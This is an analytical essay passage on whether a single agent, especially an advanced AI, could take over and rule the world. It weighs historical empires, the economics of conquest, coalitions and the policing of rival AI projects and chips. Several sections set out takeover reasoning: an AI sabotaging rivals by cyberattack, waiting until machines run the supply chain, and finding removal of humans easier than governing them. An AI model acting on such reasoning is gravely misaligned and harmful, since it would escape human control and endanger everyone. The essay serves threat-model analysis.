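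A setback of a century doesn't refute a forecast for the year 3800, since more than four centuries passed after the Caliphate broke up before the Mongols equalled its area. The setback is stronger evidence against the forecasts of 2200 and 2300, which need a fast and early reversal.

*Global State Formation* argues that decolonization has only masked the long trend. It cites the growth of international organizations and the increasing size of the leading state, from the Dutch Republic to Britain to the United States. This comparison counts only home territories. If it included colonies, the change from Britain to the United States would be a fall from 35.5 million square kilometres to less than 10 million. But American influence has reached most of the world, so land area may be a poor guide to who dominates it.

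*Is Political Evolution Over?* (Graber 2015) considers why the average population of nations grew only modestly in a century with so much war and population growth. One possibility is that unification has paused and will resume by force. The other is that it took a new form, as nations gave up a little independence to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations. Graber finds that membership rose with population density, which accounts for 75% of the variation in membership. But the analysis has only 11 data points, one per decade, and almost any two quantities that both grew during the twentieth century would be closely correlated. States also give up very little independence by joining the United Nations. Carneiro said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily.

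### Wendt's argument from recognition

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt reached a similar conclusion without fitting a curve. His argument starts from two pressures. People and groups want others to recognize them as equals with rights of their own, and will fight if denied this. States without a common ruler also compete in weapons, which makes their wars more destructive and harder to tolerate.

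Wendt describes five stages, each of which leaves a danger that pushes states into the next:

1. In a system of states, nobody recognizes anyone else's right to exist, so any war may be fatal.
2. In a society of states, governments accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully, but nothing protects them from a state that breaks the rules.
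4. Under collective security, all of them defend any member under attack, but each can still refuse to help.
5. In a world state, the duty to help is binding, and only the common authority can legitimately use organized violence.

He guessed that the process would take one or two centuries. Setbacks could delay it, but he thought that only the last stage was stable.

The main objection to Wendt's argument is that it leaves too little room for choice. Vaughn Shannon argued in 2005 that leaders and peoples can respond to the same pressures in different ways, so no single outcome is inevitable. States that fear a nuclear war can deter one another, sign treaties or avoid fighting, and could remain at the third or fourth of Wendt's stages indefinitely. The desire for recognition has also broken states up, and much of the increase in the number of countries since 1945 came from peoples who wanted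 one of their own. Wendt answers that nations could keep their identities, and even their armies, inside a world state.

Even if Wendt is right, his argument gives little support to the idea that one agent could seize the world. He thought an empire built by conquest would be unstable, because the conquered would keep struggling for the recognition it denied them. His world state might count as a singleton, but it would act by collective decision. His theory barely applies to a conqueror that could make resistance hopeless, since such a conqueror would not need to satisfy anyone's desire for recognition.

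### What stopped every contender

Nobody has ever come close to ruling the whole world. Internal problems stopped some of the most successful conquerors. Alexander's soldiers refused to march further into India in 326 BCE, and the Mongol princes turned on one another after 1259. These cases support the sceptics' arguments about subordinates and succession. Opposing coalitions or the sea stopped other conquerors, but neither would necessarily stop a ruler with no equals.

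In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer makes the best-known modern argument that nobody can dominate the world. He says that large bodies of water sharply limit what an army can do, because troops have to cross in vulnerable ships, land on a defended coast and bring their supplies after them. The Mongols failed to conquer Japan in 1274 and 1281, and neither Napoleon nor Hitler got an army across the English Channel. Mearsheimer concludes that a great power can at most hope to dominate its own region, as the United States does, and to prevent anyone else from dominating another.

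European states conquered territory across oceans, but mostly from opponents with much weaker weapons. Taagepera suggests that European technology had begun to advance faster than it could spread. Conquerors normally lose their advantage as their neighbours copy them, but the Europeans could take the next territory before its people caught up. The colonial empires broke up once the technology spread.

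This account fits the AI scenarios better than most of history, since those scenarios also depend on one side improving faster than others can copy its advances. It implies that the lead would have to last. Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security. The colonial powers never kept others from catching up for long. Mearsheimer allows a similar exception to his rule. A state could dominate the world if it gained clear nuclear superiority, meaning it could destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, though he thinks this is unlikely.

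### How often coalitions worked

Modern Europe is the standard example of states uniting against a conqueror, but even there, France defeated or outlasted five coalitions between 1792 and 1809 before a sixth captured Paris in 1814.

Coalitions against the strongest state were less successful elsewhere. William Wohlforth and colleagues studied eight cases covering more than 2,000 years, including Assyria, Rome, ancient India and China before its unification, in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They found no general tendency for states to balance against the strongest. Threatened states often hoped that others would do the fighting, could not tell early enough which state was the real danger, or failed to copy the reforms that had made the strongest state powerful. In China, Qin's rivals repeatedly formed alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with bribes and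 separate deals.

When one state failed to take over a whole region, it was often because it could not govern what it had conquered or because new powers entered from outside. This supports the sceptics' emphasis on administration over Hume's external check. A state trying to take over the whole world would face only the first of these obstacles, since no new powers could enter from outside.

### Coalitions among AIs

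Suppose one AI leads its rivals by *L* months and every AI's abilities double every *d* months. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as each rival, and if abilities simply add up, that many rivals must combine to match it. With a six-month lead, two rivals are enough if abilities double every six months, but 64 are needed if they double every month, and there may not be that many projects near the frontier.

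The abilities of separate systems probably don't simply add up. Sixty-four weaker systems may never find a flaw that one stronger system finds, but they may control far more factories, soldiers and computers than it does. The stronger system also has to turn its lead into power before the others improve, and building weapons or winning political influence could take longer than the lead lasts.

AIs might be better than states at forming coalitions. They could negotiate in seconds, and if they could inspect one another's code, they would have less reason to fear betrayal. They might also merge, as Wei Dai suggested. But the leading AI could use the same abilities to offer each rival a separate deal, as Qin did. It could also sabotage rivals by breaking into their computers before any alliance formed, and oceans would not slow such an attack. A coalition would therefore have to form early,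 perhaps before its members could be sure which AI was the danger, and Wohlforth's cases suggest that states usually found this difficult.

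## Whether conquest still pays

Even an agent that could defeat every coalition might not find conquest worth the cost. The argument that it would not has three steps:

1. Most wealth in a modern economy lies in people's skills, their trust in one another, and the networks that connect firms.
2. A conqueror can't carry these things off or make them work by force.
3. Therefore a conqueror gains less than it spends.

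Whether conquest pays involves two separate questions. The first is whether a conquered country yields more than it costs to hold, and the second is whether any surplus covers the cost of the war.

### From credit to global production

The best-known early version of the argument is Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910). Angell thought modern wealth depended on credit and contracts that crossed borders, so if a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants too. He also noted that investors paid more for weak Belgium's bonds than for powerful Germany's, so they evidently did not think armies made a country's wealth safer.

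World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that Angell had called war irrational, not impossible, so the First World War did not refute him, though people often say it did. Jones (1915) gave a better reply in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, arguing that a conqueror could make some economic gain, but considerably less than the war cost.

The political scientist Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, updated the argument with four changes in how rich countries produce things:

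- **Skilled work.** An occupier can easily see whether a farm labourer is working, but not whether a programmer is. Close supervision also tends to reduce innovation, and investors avoid risky projects when an invader might confiscate the profits.
- **Dispersed production.** A car's engine may come from one country and its transmission from another. An invader who captures the transmission factory still needs the other parts, and foreign buyers will look for a safer supplier.
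- **Alliances between firms.** Companies in different countries develop technology together, so an invader may capture only part of it.
- **Foreign investment.** Companies can buy what an army would have to seize. By 1989, American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations.

Money can also leave a country before an invader seizes it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its troops searched the banks' computers and found that the deposits had already gone abroad.

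Brooks acknowledges that he has no strong test of his theory, because nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. Several of his points also depend on part of the world remaining outside the conqueror's control. A conqueror of the whole world would own both the engine factory and the transmission factory, and neither money nor customers could go elsewhere. But such a conqueror would still have difficulty supervising skilled people.

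### What Germany took from France

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) concluded that a ruthless conqueror can profit from an industrial society. He studied the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He argued that city workers who grow no food have to work or starve, and that technology that helps people organize also helps the police watch them. Conquerors gained little when they held back, as Germany did in Belgium during the First World War. He estimated that an unwilling industrial vassal was worth about half as much as a committed ally.

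Occupied France is the clearest case of conquest paying. Germany demanded "occupation costs" far above its actual costs and used the money to buy French goods. A French finance official later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) estimates that the payments took 37% of French output in 1941 and 1942 and 55.5% in 1943. White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* puts total payments at 111% of France's 1939 output, or 147% including looted goods.

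A simple account shows whether such an occupation pays. Let *Y* be the country's output before the conquest, *l* the fraction lost through resistance and disruption, *s* the share of the remainder that the conqueror takes, and *G* the cost of the garrison and administrators. The conqueror's yearly gain is

s(1 − l)Y − G.

If France's prewar output, *Y*, is 100, its output in 1943 was about 75, and Germany took 55.5% of that, or about 42. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that until 1943 fewer than 40,000 Germans, many of them unfit or too old to fight, administered the whole country of about 40 million people. Even if each administrator cost ten times what an average French person had produced before the war, *G* would be only 1. Germany therefore gained about 41% of France's prewar annual output that year.

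Resistance probably caused little of the fall in output. Occhino and colleagues report Liberman's view that the main cause was a shortage of raw materials. Germany had also moved nearly 1.4 million French prisoners and workers to its own farms and factories by the autumn of 1943, so Germany gained some of the output France lost.

The garrison cost little because the French government at Vichy did most of the work of running the country. Its leaders cooperated because they expected Germany to win the war and wanted a good place in postwar Europe. When Germany began drafting workers, many young people fled to join the Resistance. France also could not have kept paying at this rate for long. Its public debt rose from 98% of output in 1939 to 216% in 1944, and official rations fell to 1,200 calories a day at their lowest.

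### How far the French case generalizes

Germany was far more brutal in Eastern Europe than in France, yet it got less per person from the east, so ruthlessness alone doesn't explain its success in France. According to the Wilson Center's *Occupied Economies*, German orders kept western factories running, while plunder in the east led to partisan warfare and economic collapse. Threats seem to have worked best when people who obeyed could still earn a living.

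Brooks adds that Liberman's sample is biased because it leaves out populations that resist fiercely enough to defeat the invader, or at least to prevent any exploitation. France may have been easy to occupy for the same reasons that it was easy to defeat, and Britain might have been much harder to occupy.

The Soviet empire is Liberman's weakest case. Brooks cites an estimate that the empire cost as much as 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, almost two-thirds of it in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the region came to $17 billion a year. Liberman replies that the satellites spent more than this on their own armies, which added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that those armies would have fought loyally for Moscow.

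Alex Danchev objected in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that Liberman defines profit too narrowly. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and stronger coalitions later destroyed both Hitler's empire and Japan's. Liberman agrees that opposition from other powers makes most conquests unprofitable, but an agent with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less to fear from it. Liberman's narrow account therefore fits the AI scenarios better than it fits most of history.

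### Conquest since 1945

Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that states have mostly stopped trying to conquer whole countries but still seize small areas. If conquest had become worthless, they should have stopped doing that too. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small one and tried to avoid war, preferring places with few people and no garrison. Altman concludes that states are avoiding war rather than conquest itself.

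These seizures are weak evidence on whether conquest is profitable. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) found that the material value of land largely fails to explain them. States often seize land to be seen doing it, and officers may promote a seizure to advance their careers. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, also stresses image, domestic politics and military ambition.

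RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an outlier because Russia tried to take an entire country. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russian military spending rose from about $66 billion in 2021 to $149 billion in 2024, so Russia spent about $83 billion more in 2024 than in 2021. Ukraine's economy produced about $200 billion in 2021. If Russia had captured all of it intact and taken the same share that Germany took from France in 1943, it would have collected about $111 billion a year.

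By the end of 2025, however, Russia held only about a fifth of Ukraine. At the same rate, an undamaged fifth of the economy would have yielded about $22 billion a year, but the war had wrecked much of it. The fighting ruined the large steelworks at Mariupol. Russia captured Europe's largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia, but its six reactors sent no electricity to the grid after September 2022. The invasion has been a bad investment, mainly because Ukraine fought back effectively, so it is weaker evidence of what Russia could have extracted after a quick victory.

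### When machines do the work

Liberman and Brooks both assume that conquered people have to do the work. Brooks notes that land used to be the main source of wealth, and that a conqueror could take it. Conquerors could again seize the main sources of wealth if machines could do nearly every job, including building and repairing other machines. The conqueror would bring the skills as software and need only land, energy, minerals and computing power.

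The table compares France with an imaginary country whose people are much more hostile. All the figures in the last two columns are invented.

| | France, 1943 | Hostile country, human workers | Hostile country, machine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before conquest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lost through resistance and disruption | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Left for workers, or for machine upkeep | 33 | 30 | 20 |
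| Taken by the conqueror | 42 | 10 | 50 |
| Garrison and administration | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Net gain | 41 | −5 | 35 |

Occupying the hostile country loses money when the conqueror depends on human workers, as opponents of conquest expect. If machines do the work instead, the occupation becomes profitable even though the garrison costs just as much. People can still sabotage power lines, but strikes and slow work no longer matter. The conqueror also has no economic reason to feed anyone, so people lose the protection their usefulness gave them.

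The table leaves out the cost of the machines, which the conqueror could have used at home. If the conqueror already has empty desert and unused sunlight, seizing more land adds very little. Conquest is worthwhile only when the conqueror is short of something the other country has and taking it is cheaper than buying it. If the owners of a copper mine would sell their output for 30 a year, nobody gains by spending 40 a year to occupy the mine.

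### Dependence on human suppliers

An AI that seized power before machines could do everything would still need people. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Most of those chips come from Taiwan. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded.

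A conqueror that lost these suppliers would have to rely on the chips it already had. If a fifth of them failed each year, about half would be left after three years and a third after five. The conqueror would therefore have a strong reason to keep the suppliers working or to build replacements before it attacked.

This protection covers only chip engineers and the people who supply them, not someone whose job a machine can already do. The French case also suggests that a conqueror can get useful work from unwilling people. Force is less reliable with engineers, since one of them could introduce a tiny fault that nobody finds for months. But an AI would stop depending on people once machines could run the whole supply chain themselves, and it could wait until then.

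### Taking control at a loss

An agent might also conquer for security. Liberman deliberately excludes the benefit of neutralizing a hostile neighbour from his accounts, yet governments often care more about security than about money. The Soviet Union kept subsidizing Eastern Europe partly because it wanted a buffer against the West.

Suppose an agent has an income of 1,000 a year and would lose 5 a year by holding a rival's territory. If the rival has a 1% chance each year of permanently destroying that income, leaving the rival alone costs the agent an average of 10 in the first year and more in later years. Conquest is then worthwhile despite the loss of 5 a year, provided the war is cheap and does not create a greater danger.

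Even if the three-step argument were sound, it would rule out only profit as a powerful agent's motive for interfering with others. The agent might still want security, and it might get that by disarming its rivals, without paying to occupy them.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Conquest may be unnecessary if one economy can grow much larger than all the others. Britain industrialized first, but the economist Angus Maddison estimated that its share of world output rose only from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870. Other countries then caught up. *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could produce a different result, because growth might speed up as an economy gets larger.

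Two economies that both grow exponentially at 5% a year keep the same relative size. Suppose instead that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts twice as large as the follower and grows at 10% a year at first, while the follower grows at 5%. After *t* years the leader's size is 2/(1 − 0.1*t*) and the follower's is 1/(1 − 0.05*t*). The leader is three times as large after five years and eleven times as large after nine. The formula makes the leader infinitely large in year ten, so growth this fast can't continue, but the gap could become enormous before physical limits slowed the growth.

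How soon a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world depends largely on how quickly others copy its technology. A country with a quarter of world output that grew at 30% a year, while everyone else grew at 3%, would have 90% of world output after about 14 years. If the others used the same technology to grow at 20%, reaching that share would take about 41 years. The leader could slow the copying by keeping its best AI secret and refusing to export advanced chips.

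A US economy that kept doubling would also need somewhere to put its power stations and factories. The United States has about 7% of the world's land outside Antarctica, so it would eventually need foreign land, the oceans or space. Other countries could refuse to sell, but the United States could offer them more than their entire national income.

Economic size alone would not let the leader dominate the world. North Korea produces far less than 1% of world output, yet its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack. A leader with 99% of world output would still need a way to neutralize such weapons, but it could spend far more on doing so than its opponents could spend on keeping them.

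## Dominating the world and administering it

Most of the sceptical arguments are about administering the world, but an agent that could keep everyone else disarmed could dominate the world without running its farms, schools or railways.

| Argument | Against a ruler who administers the world | Against a ruler who only dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Control loss | Strong in any organization with many levels | Weak, because the ruler gives few orders and can check the results |
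| Disloyal subordinates | Strong if the officials are human | Just as strong if the soldiers and inspectors are human |
| Dispersed knowledge | Strong if the ruler wants to satisfy people's wants | Weak, because the ruler mainly needs to know about threats |
| Communication delay | Weak on Earth | Weak on Earth, strong between stars |
| Subjects who want different things | Strong, because they must share many policies | Weak unless they can rebel |
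| Overstretch | Strong if the ruler must garrison every region | Weaker, because the ruler has fewer commitments |
| Succession | Strong if the ruler dies or replaces itself | Just as strong |
| Hostile coalitions | Strong until the ruler disarms its rivals | Strong until the ruler disarms its rivals |
| Poor returns from conquest | Strong if the ruler wants profit | Weak if the ruler wants security |

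Control loss illustrates the difference between dominating the world and administering it. A business could be ruined if its workers carried out only 39% of what its leaders wanted, as in the earlier example with ten levels. But suppose an order to dismantle a missile site has a 39% chance of success, and the ruler can see whether the site is still there. The ruler can then repeat the order if it fails, and if each attempt is independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is less than 1%.

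Disloyalty may be an even bigger problem for domination than for administration. Domination takes fewer people, but they need weapons. A general who changes sides can overthrow the ruler, which is worse for the ruler than a tax collector stealing money.

A ruler who dominates the world without administering it could keep the benefits of decentralization by leaving the economy alone and stepping in only when somebody built something dangerous. *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) argues that even if technology eliminated the costs of coordination, decentralization would still have two advantages, because independent agents try more varied things and know their own surroundings.

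On the other hand, domination is less forgiving of mistakes. The Soviet Union survived decades of chronic shortages, but a ruler who overlooks one project capable of overthrowing it might not survive the year. A ruler who only dominates has fewer things to get right than an administrator does, but has to get them right almost every time.

### British rule in India

In 1901 the Indian Civil Service, the elite corps at the top of the British administration, had about 1,000 members, nearly all of them British. India had 294 million people, so there was one member for every 294,000 people. At that ratio, about 27,000 officials could govern today's world.

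That figure understates the task, because hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and village officers did the daily work. Britain also kept an army of about 220,000 in India, roughly a third of them British. The same ratio of soldiers to people today would require about six million soldiers worldwide, far fewer than already serve in the world's armed forces.

About a fifth of India's population lived in some 560 princely states, which covered two-fifths of its land. The princes collected their own taxes and ran their own courts. They could not make war or deal with foreign powers, and the larger states had to accept a British Resident, an official who advised the prince and reported on him. Britain could remove a prince who caused trouble, as it did in Baroda in 1875. A singleton that enforced only a few background conditions, as Bostrom imagines, would treat the whole world in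 much the same way.

This kind of control was cheap, but it tended to grow. From 1798 the East India Company, which governed British territory in India until 1858, offered princes protection if they paid for its troops. When the ruler of Awadh fell behind on payments, the Company took about half his land in 1801. It annexed the rest in 1856, claiming that Awadh was badly governed. Many of the Company's Indian soldiers came from Awadh, and when much of its Bengal army mutinied in 1857, Awadh became a centre of the rebellion.

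Britain needed more than a year to put the rebellion down. It then stopped annexing princely states, raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands. Most of the princes had stayed loyal or neutral, and the arrangement lasted almost ninety more years. British domination had grown into administration, but Britain could stop this process when it became dangerous.

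The British depended on Indian cooperation throughout their rule. Mohandas Gandhi wrote in 1909, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." In February 1946 about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British officials could no longer count on Indian soldiers and police to obey. Britain left the following year. An AI that ruled through human soldiers and officials would also depend on their cooperation, unless it had enough machines of its own to replace them.

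### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not try to rule the world by force, partly because it probably couldn't have. It had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

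The United States also knew too little to police a ban on nuclear weapons. Its intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A country that can't tell how close its rival is to a bomb doesn't know when it has to act. Even with a nuclear monopoly and the great destructive power it gave, the United States lacked the information and troops it needed to dominate the world.

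The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to threaten or attack the Soviet Union. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks why human groups with a decisive advantage might hold back, and whether the same reasons would restrain an AI.

People usually get less benefit from each additional unit of a resource. Bostrom observes that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. If the value of territory rises with the square root of its size, ten times the territory is worth only 3.2 times as much, so a 10% chance of it is worth 0.32, compared with 1 for keeping the current territory. An AI that valued every unit equally would be indifferent to this gamble, and would accept it if the prize were eleven times its current territory.

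People also don't always try to get the best expected result. They may settle for a good enough result, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think their position requires. They are unsure what would happen if they won, since many successful revolutions have disappointed the people who made them. Bostrom suggests that an AI might follow none of these rules, and that a superintelligence might foresee the consequences of winning more clearly.

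Bostrom adds that conspirators have reason to fear one another. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40. A faction of 35 could then exclude 25 of the 60, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the remaining 15. Anyone in the original group might end up excluded, so everyone has reason to uphold the existing rules. Copies of an AI would have the same fear only if each wanted power for itself.

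Finally, Bostrom points out that a large enough technological lead would make conquest much less risky and destructive. He imagines a country that could safely disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or could persuade their people to disarm.

The cost has little to do with whether the ruler is a machine, since a human government might press the button too. The other reasons depend on what an AI would want. Bostrom shows that an AI could lack human caution, not that it would. An AI trained on human writing might pick up some of our reluctance. But Harmon's figures suggest that a first strike in the 1940s would have brought heavy losses and might have failed, so American restraint then tells us little about an agent that expected to win with few losses.

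### Making the world easier to control

A ruler who finds a society too complicated to control can make it simpler. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argues that governments have long tried to make people and land "legible", meaning easy for officials to count, tax and supervise from far away. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people without permanent surnames to take them from an official catalogue.

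Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because an official could easily estimate how much timber they held. The first generation of trees grew well, but later generations were often 20–30% less productive, partly because the foresters had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil healthy.

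Soviet collective farms were a more brutal case. Scott judges that they failed at growing food but succeeded in helping the state take it. Officials could find out what one large farm produced far more easily than what thousands of separate households did.

Simplification can also raise the limit on how large a domain one agent can control, which is (*s*/*c*)^(1/(*a* − 1)). Suppose it halves *c*, the cost of control, but makes the domain 20% less productive, which lowers *s* by 20%. The ratio *s*/*c* then rises by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If *a*, which describes how fast the cost rises with size, is 1.5, the limit rises by a factor of 1.6², or about 2.6, so the ruler can control much more of the society even though it is poorer.

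Scott wrote his book to warn that planners destroy practical knowledge they don't understand. That is a good warning for a ruler who cares about the results, but an indifferent ruler can let its subjects bear most of the losses. Even so, a simplified world may be more fragile. Foresters who ruined one wood could bring in plants from another, but a ruler who had simplified the whole world would have no other source.

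### Rule without subjects

The most extreme way to simplify governing the world would be to remove its people, a possibility LessWrong's encyclopedia raises. Nobody would then be left to rebel, hide income or sell secrets.

Around 1230, some advisers to the Mongol khan Ögedei proposed to clear northern China of its farmers and use the land as pasture. Another adviser, Yelü Chucai, answered that taxing the farmers could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and more than 20,000 tonnes of grain a year. Ögedei let him try, and the taxes came in. The farmers survived because their taxes were worth more than the pasture, but a conqueror whose machines could do all their work would not have that reason to spare them.

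If the sceptical arguments are right, the difficulty of governing people could make an AI more likely to eliminate them. The harder it is to govern eight billion people, the more an agent that doesn't need them would gain by getting rid of them. The claim that no AI could manage human society is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think an AI would try to manage it.

If the ruler removed everyone, it would still have to coordinate its copies, choose between uses of its resources, judge its successors, and deal with any other AIs. It could not safely attack until machines ran the whole supply chain for chips and power, and the attack might fail. But none of these problems comes from governing people, so most of the evidence from empires and planned economies would no longer apply.

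### How policing can grow into administration

The sceptic's best reply is that domination takes more work than it seems to. To stop people from building a dangerous technology, a ruler has to watch everything they might use to build it. If those things are common enough, the ruler ends up supervising everyday life.

A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal came to a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons in 1946. It thought a ban that relied only on inspectors would provide no security, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. The Baruch Plan adopted much of this proposal.

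Instead, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants without running them, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. This system has worked better than the committee expected, but not well enough for a ruler who could not tolerate a single failure. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s that inspectors did not find until after the Gulf War of 1991.

Iraq then showed how policing a country's weapons can lead to managing its trade. To prevent Iraq from rearming, the United Nations restricted its trade, which left its people short of food and medicine. From 1996 to 2003, the UN supervised the sale of about $64 billion of Iraqi oil and decided what the government could buy with the money. Officials examined import contracts one by one because some civilian goods, such as water treatment equipment, might also help to make weapons.

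They did so because they wanted to prevent rearmament without starving the population. A ruler who didn't care about Iraqis could have blocked all the trade without examining any of it. Policing therefore grows into administration mostly when the ruler also wants its subjects to prosper, or needs what they produce. An indifferent ruler can use crude bans, as long as the people harmed by them can't fight back.

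### Policing rival AI projects

An AI ruler would have to prevent anyone from building a rival. It might deal with existing projects quickly through a cyberattack, which *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers the fastest route to a decisive advantage, because the leading AI could delete its competitors' models or quietly insert errors into their code. But it could not delete copies on disks disconnected from any network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

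The ruler would then have to stop people from training new models, and this would get harder as training became more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take

10^26/6^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22

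in five years. That starting point is realistic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations.

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If the ruler seized those companies' share, others would still have the equivalent of about five million H100s. The table shows how many projects those chips could support if their number stayed the same.

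| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day training run | Projects that five million H100s could support at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 170 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 37,000 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | 1.3 million |

A project that needs 29,000 chips fills a large building and uses as much electricity as a town, while one that needs four chips fits in a cupboard. About two dozen high-end gaming cards could do the four chips' work, so the ruler would have to watch gamers as well as data centres.

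Near-perfect policing would not be enough. If each of 1.3 million possible sites had a one-in-a-million chance each year of hosting a serious project that escaped notice, the annual chance of at least one such project would be about 73%. To lower that chance to 1%, the ruler would have to cut the risk at each site to about one in 130 million.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, draws a similar lesson from Kaplan's figure for today's governments. Many proposed treaties on AI rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, if they are not already. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

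The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues derive it from only three families of models, and their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less computing power later developers need to match an existing model, which is closer to what a ruler would worry about. Its central forecast is 20-fold for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. The paper relies partly on models such as Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of computing power for their ability and so were easy to match with less.

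At a twofold rate, a project would still need about 900 H100s after five years. At a 20-fold rate, a single H100 could do the job in less than a day, which suggests that such a rate can't continue for long. The ruler could also slow the improvement. Today's rate comes from a large industry that employs thousands of researchers and publishes some of its results. People working in secret with a few chips would probably progress much more slowly.

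### Chips and the ruler's own progress

The ruler's strongest tool would be control of the chip supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the leading AI chip designers depend on one company, TSMC in Taiwan, for advanced manufacturing and packaging. Existing chips are also concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. These sites are far easier to find than millions of privately owned computers.

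Control of new chips would matter a great deal because the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued and efficiency improved sixfold a year, the world's chips could support about 16 times as many projects each year as the year before.

Stopping chip production would not be enough by itself. If no one could buy new chips and a fifth of the old ones failed each year, the number of possible projects would still rise by a factor of 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 a year. After five years, only 1.6 million of the five million H100s would still work, but they could support about 440,000 projects.

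But the ruler only has to watch chips, not projects that exist only on paper, and greater efficiency doesn't create more chips. In this example the ruler owns 12 million H100s and everyone else owns five million, so it has more than two chips for each one it must watch. It could also follow Scott's governments and make the chips legible. If every new chip reported its location and ran only approved programs, the ruler could let people keep using AI while the old chips wore out. If a fifth of the remaining old chips failed each year, only about 11% would be left after ten years.

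A ruler could also catch small projects by limiting what a model can do instead of how many chips it uses. Kaplan discusses such a limit for AI companies, based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A ruler that used this kind of limit would have to test every model, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

The ruler's own progress would also help. On the scale Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 a year. After five years at that rate, the ruler would be 2.75 points ahead of a newcomer that had just matched today's best models, which is 2.6 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newcomer that far behind would probably lose a direct contest, but it might still sabotage a power station or help someone make a dangerous virus.

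This protection lasts only while the ruler keeps improving. If it stopped upgrading itself because upgrades could change its goals, everyone else's methods might continue to improve. Even if training it had taken a thousand times as much computing power as today's models, a sixfold annual improvement in those methods would erase that advantage in less than four years. The ruler would then have to watch every computer able to produce its equal, and the number of such computers would grow each year until it stopped the research or took control of the chips.
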